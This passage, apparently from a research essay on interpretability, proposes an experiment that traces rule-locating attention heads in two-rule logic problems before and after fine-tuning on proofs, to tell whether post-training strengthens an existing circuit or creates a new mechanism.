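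None of these experiments traced a logic circuit before and after post-training. Researchers could start with Hong and colleagues' two-rule problems. They could find the heads that locate the right rule in a pretrained model, fine-tune the model on proofs, and repeat the search. If the same heads still located the right rule, researchers could copy only those heads' new weights into the original model. A large improvement would mean that post-training had mostly strengthened an existing circuit. If the fine-tuned model instead relied on heads that previously had no effect on these problems, even when the original model answered correctly, that would be much better evidence for a new mechanism than anything reported so far.
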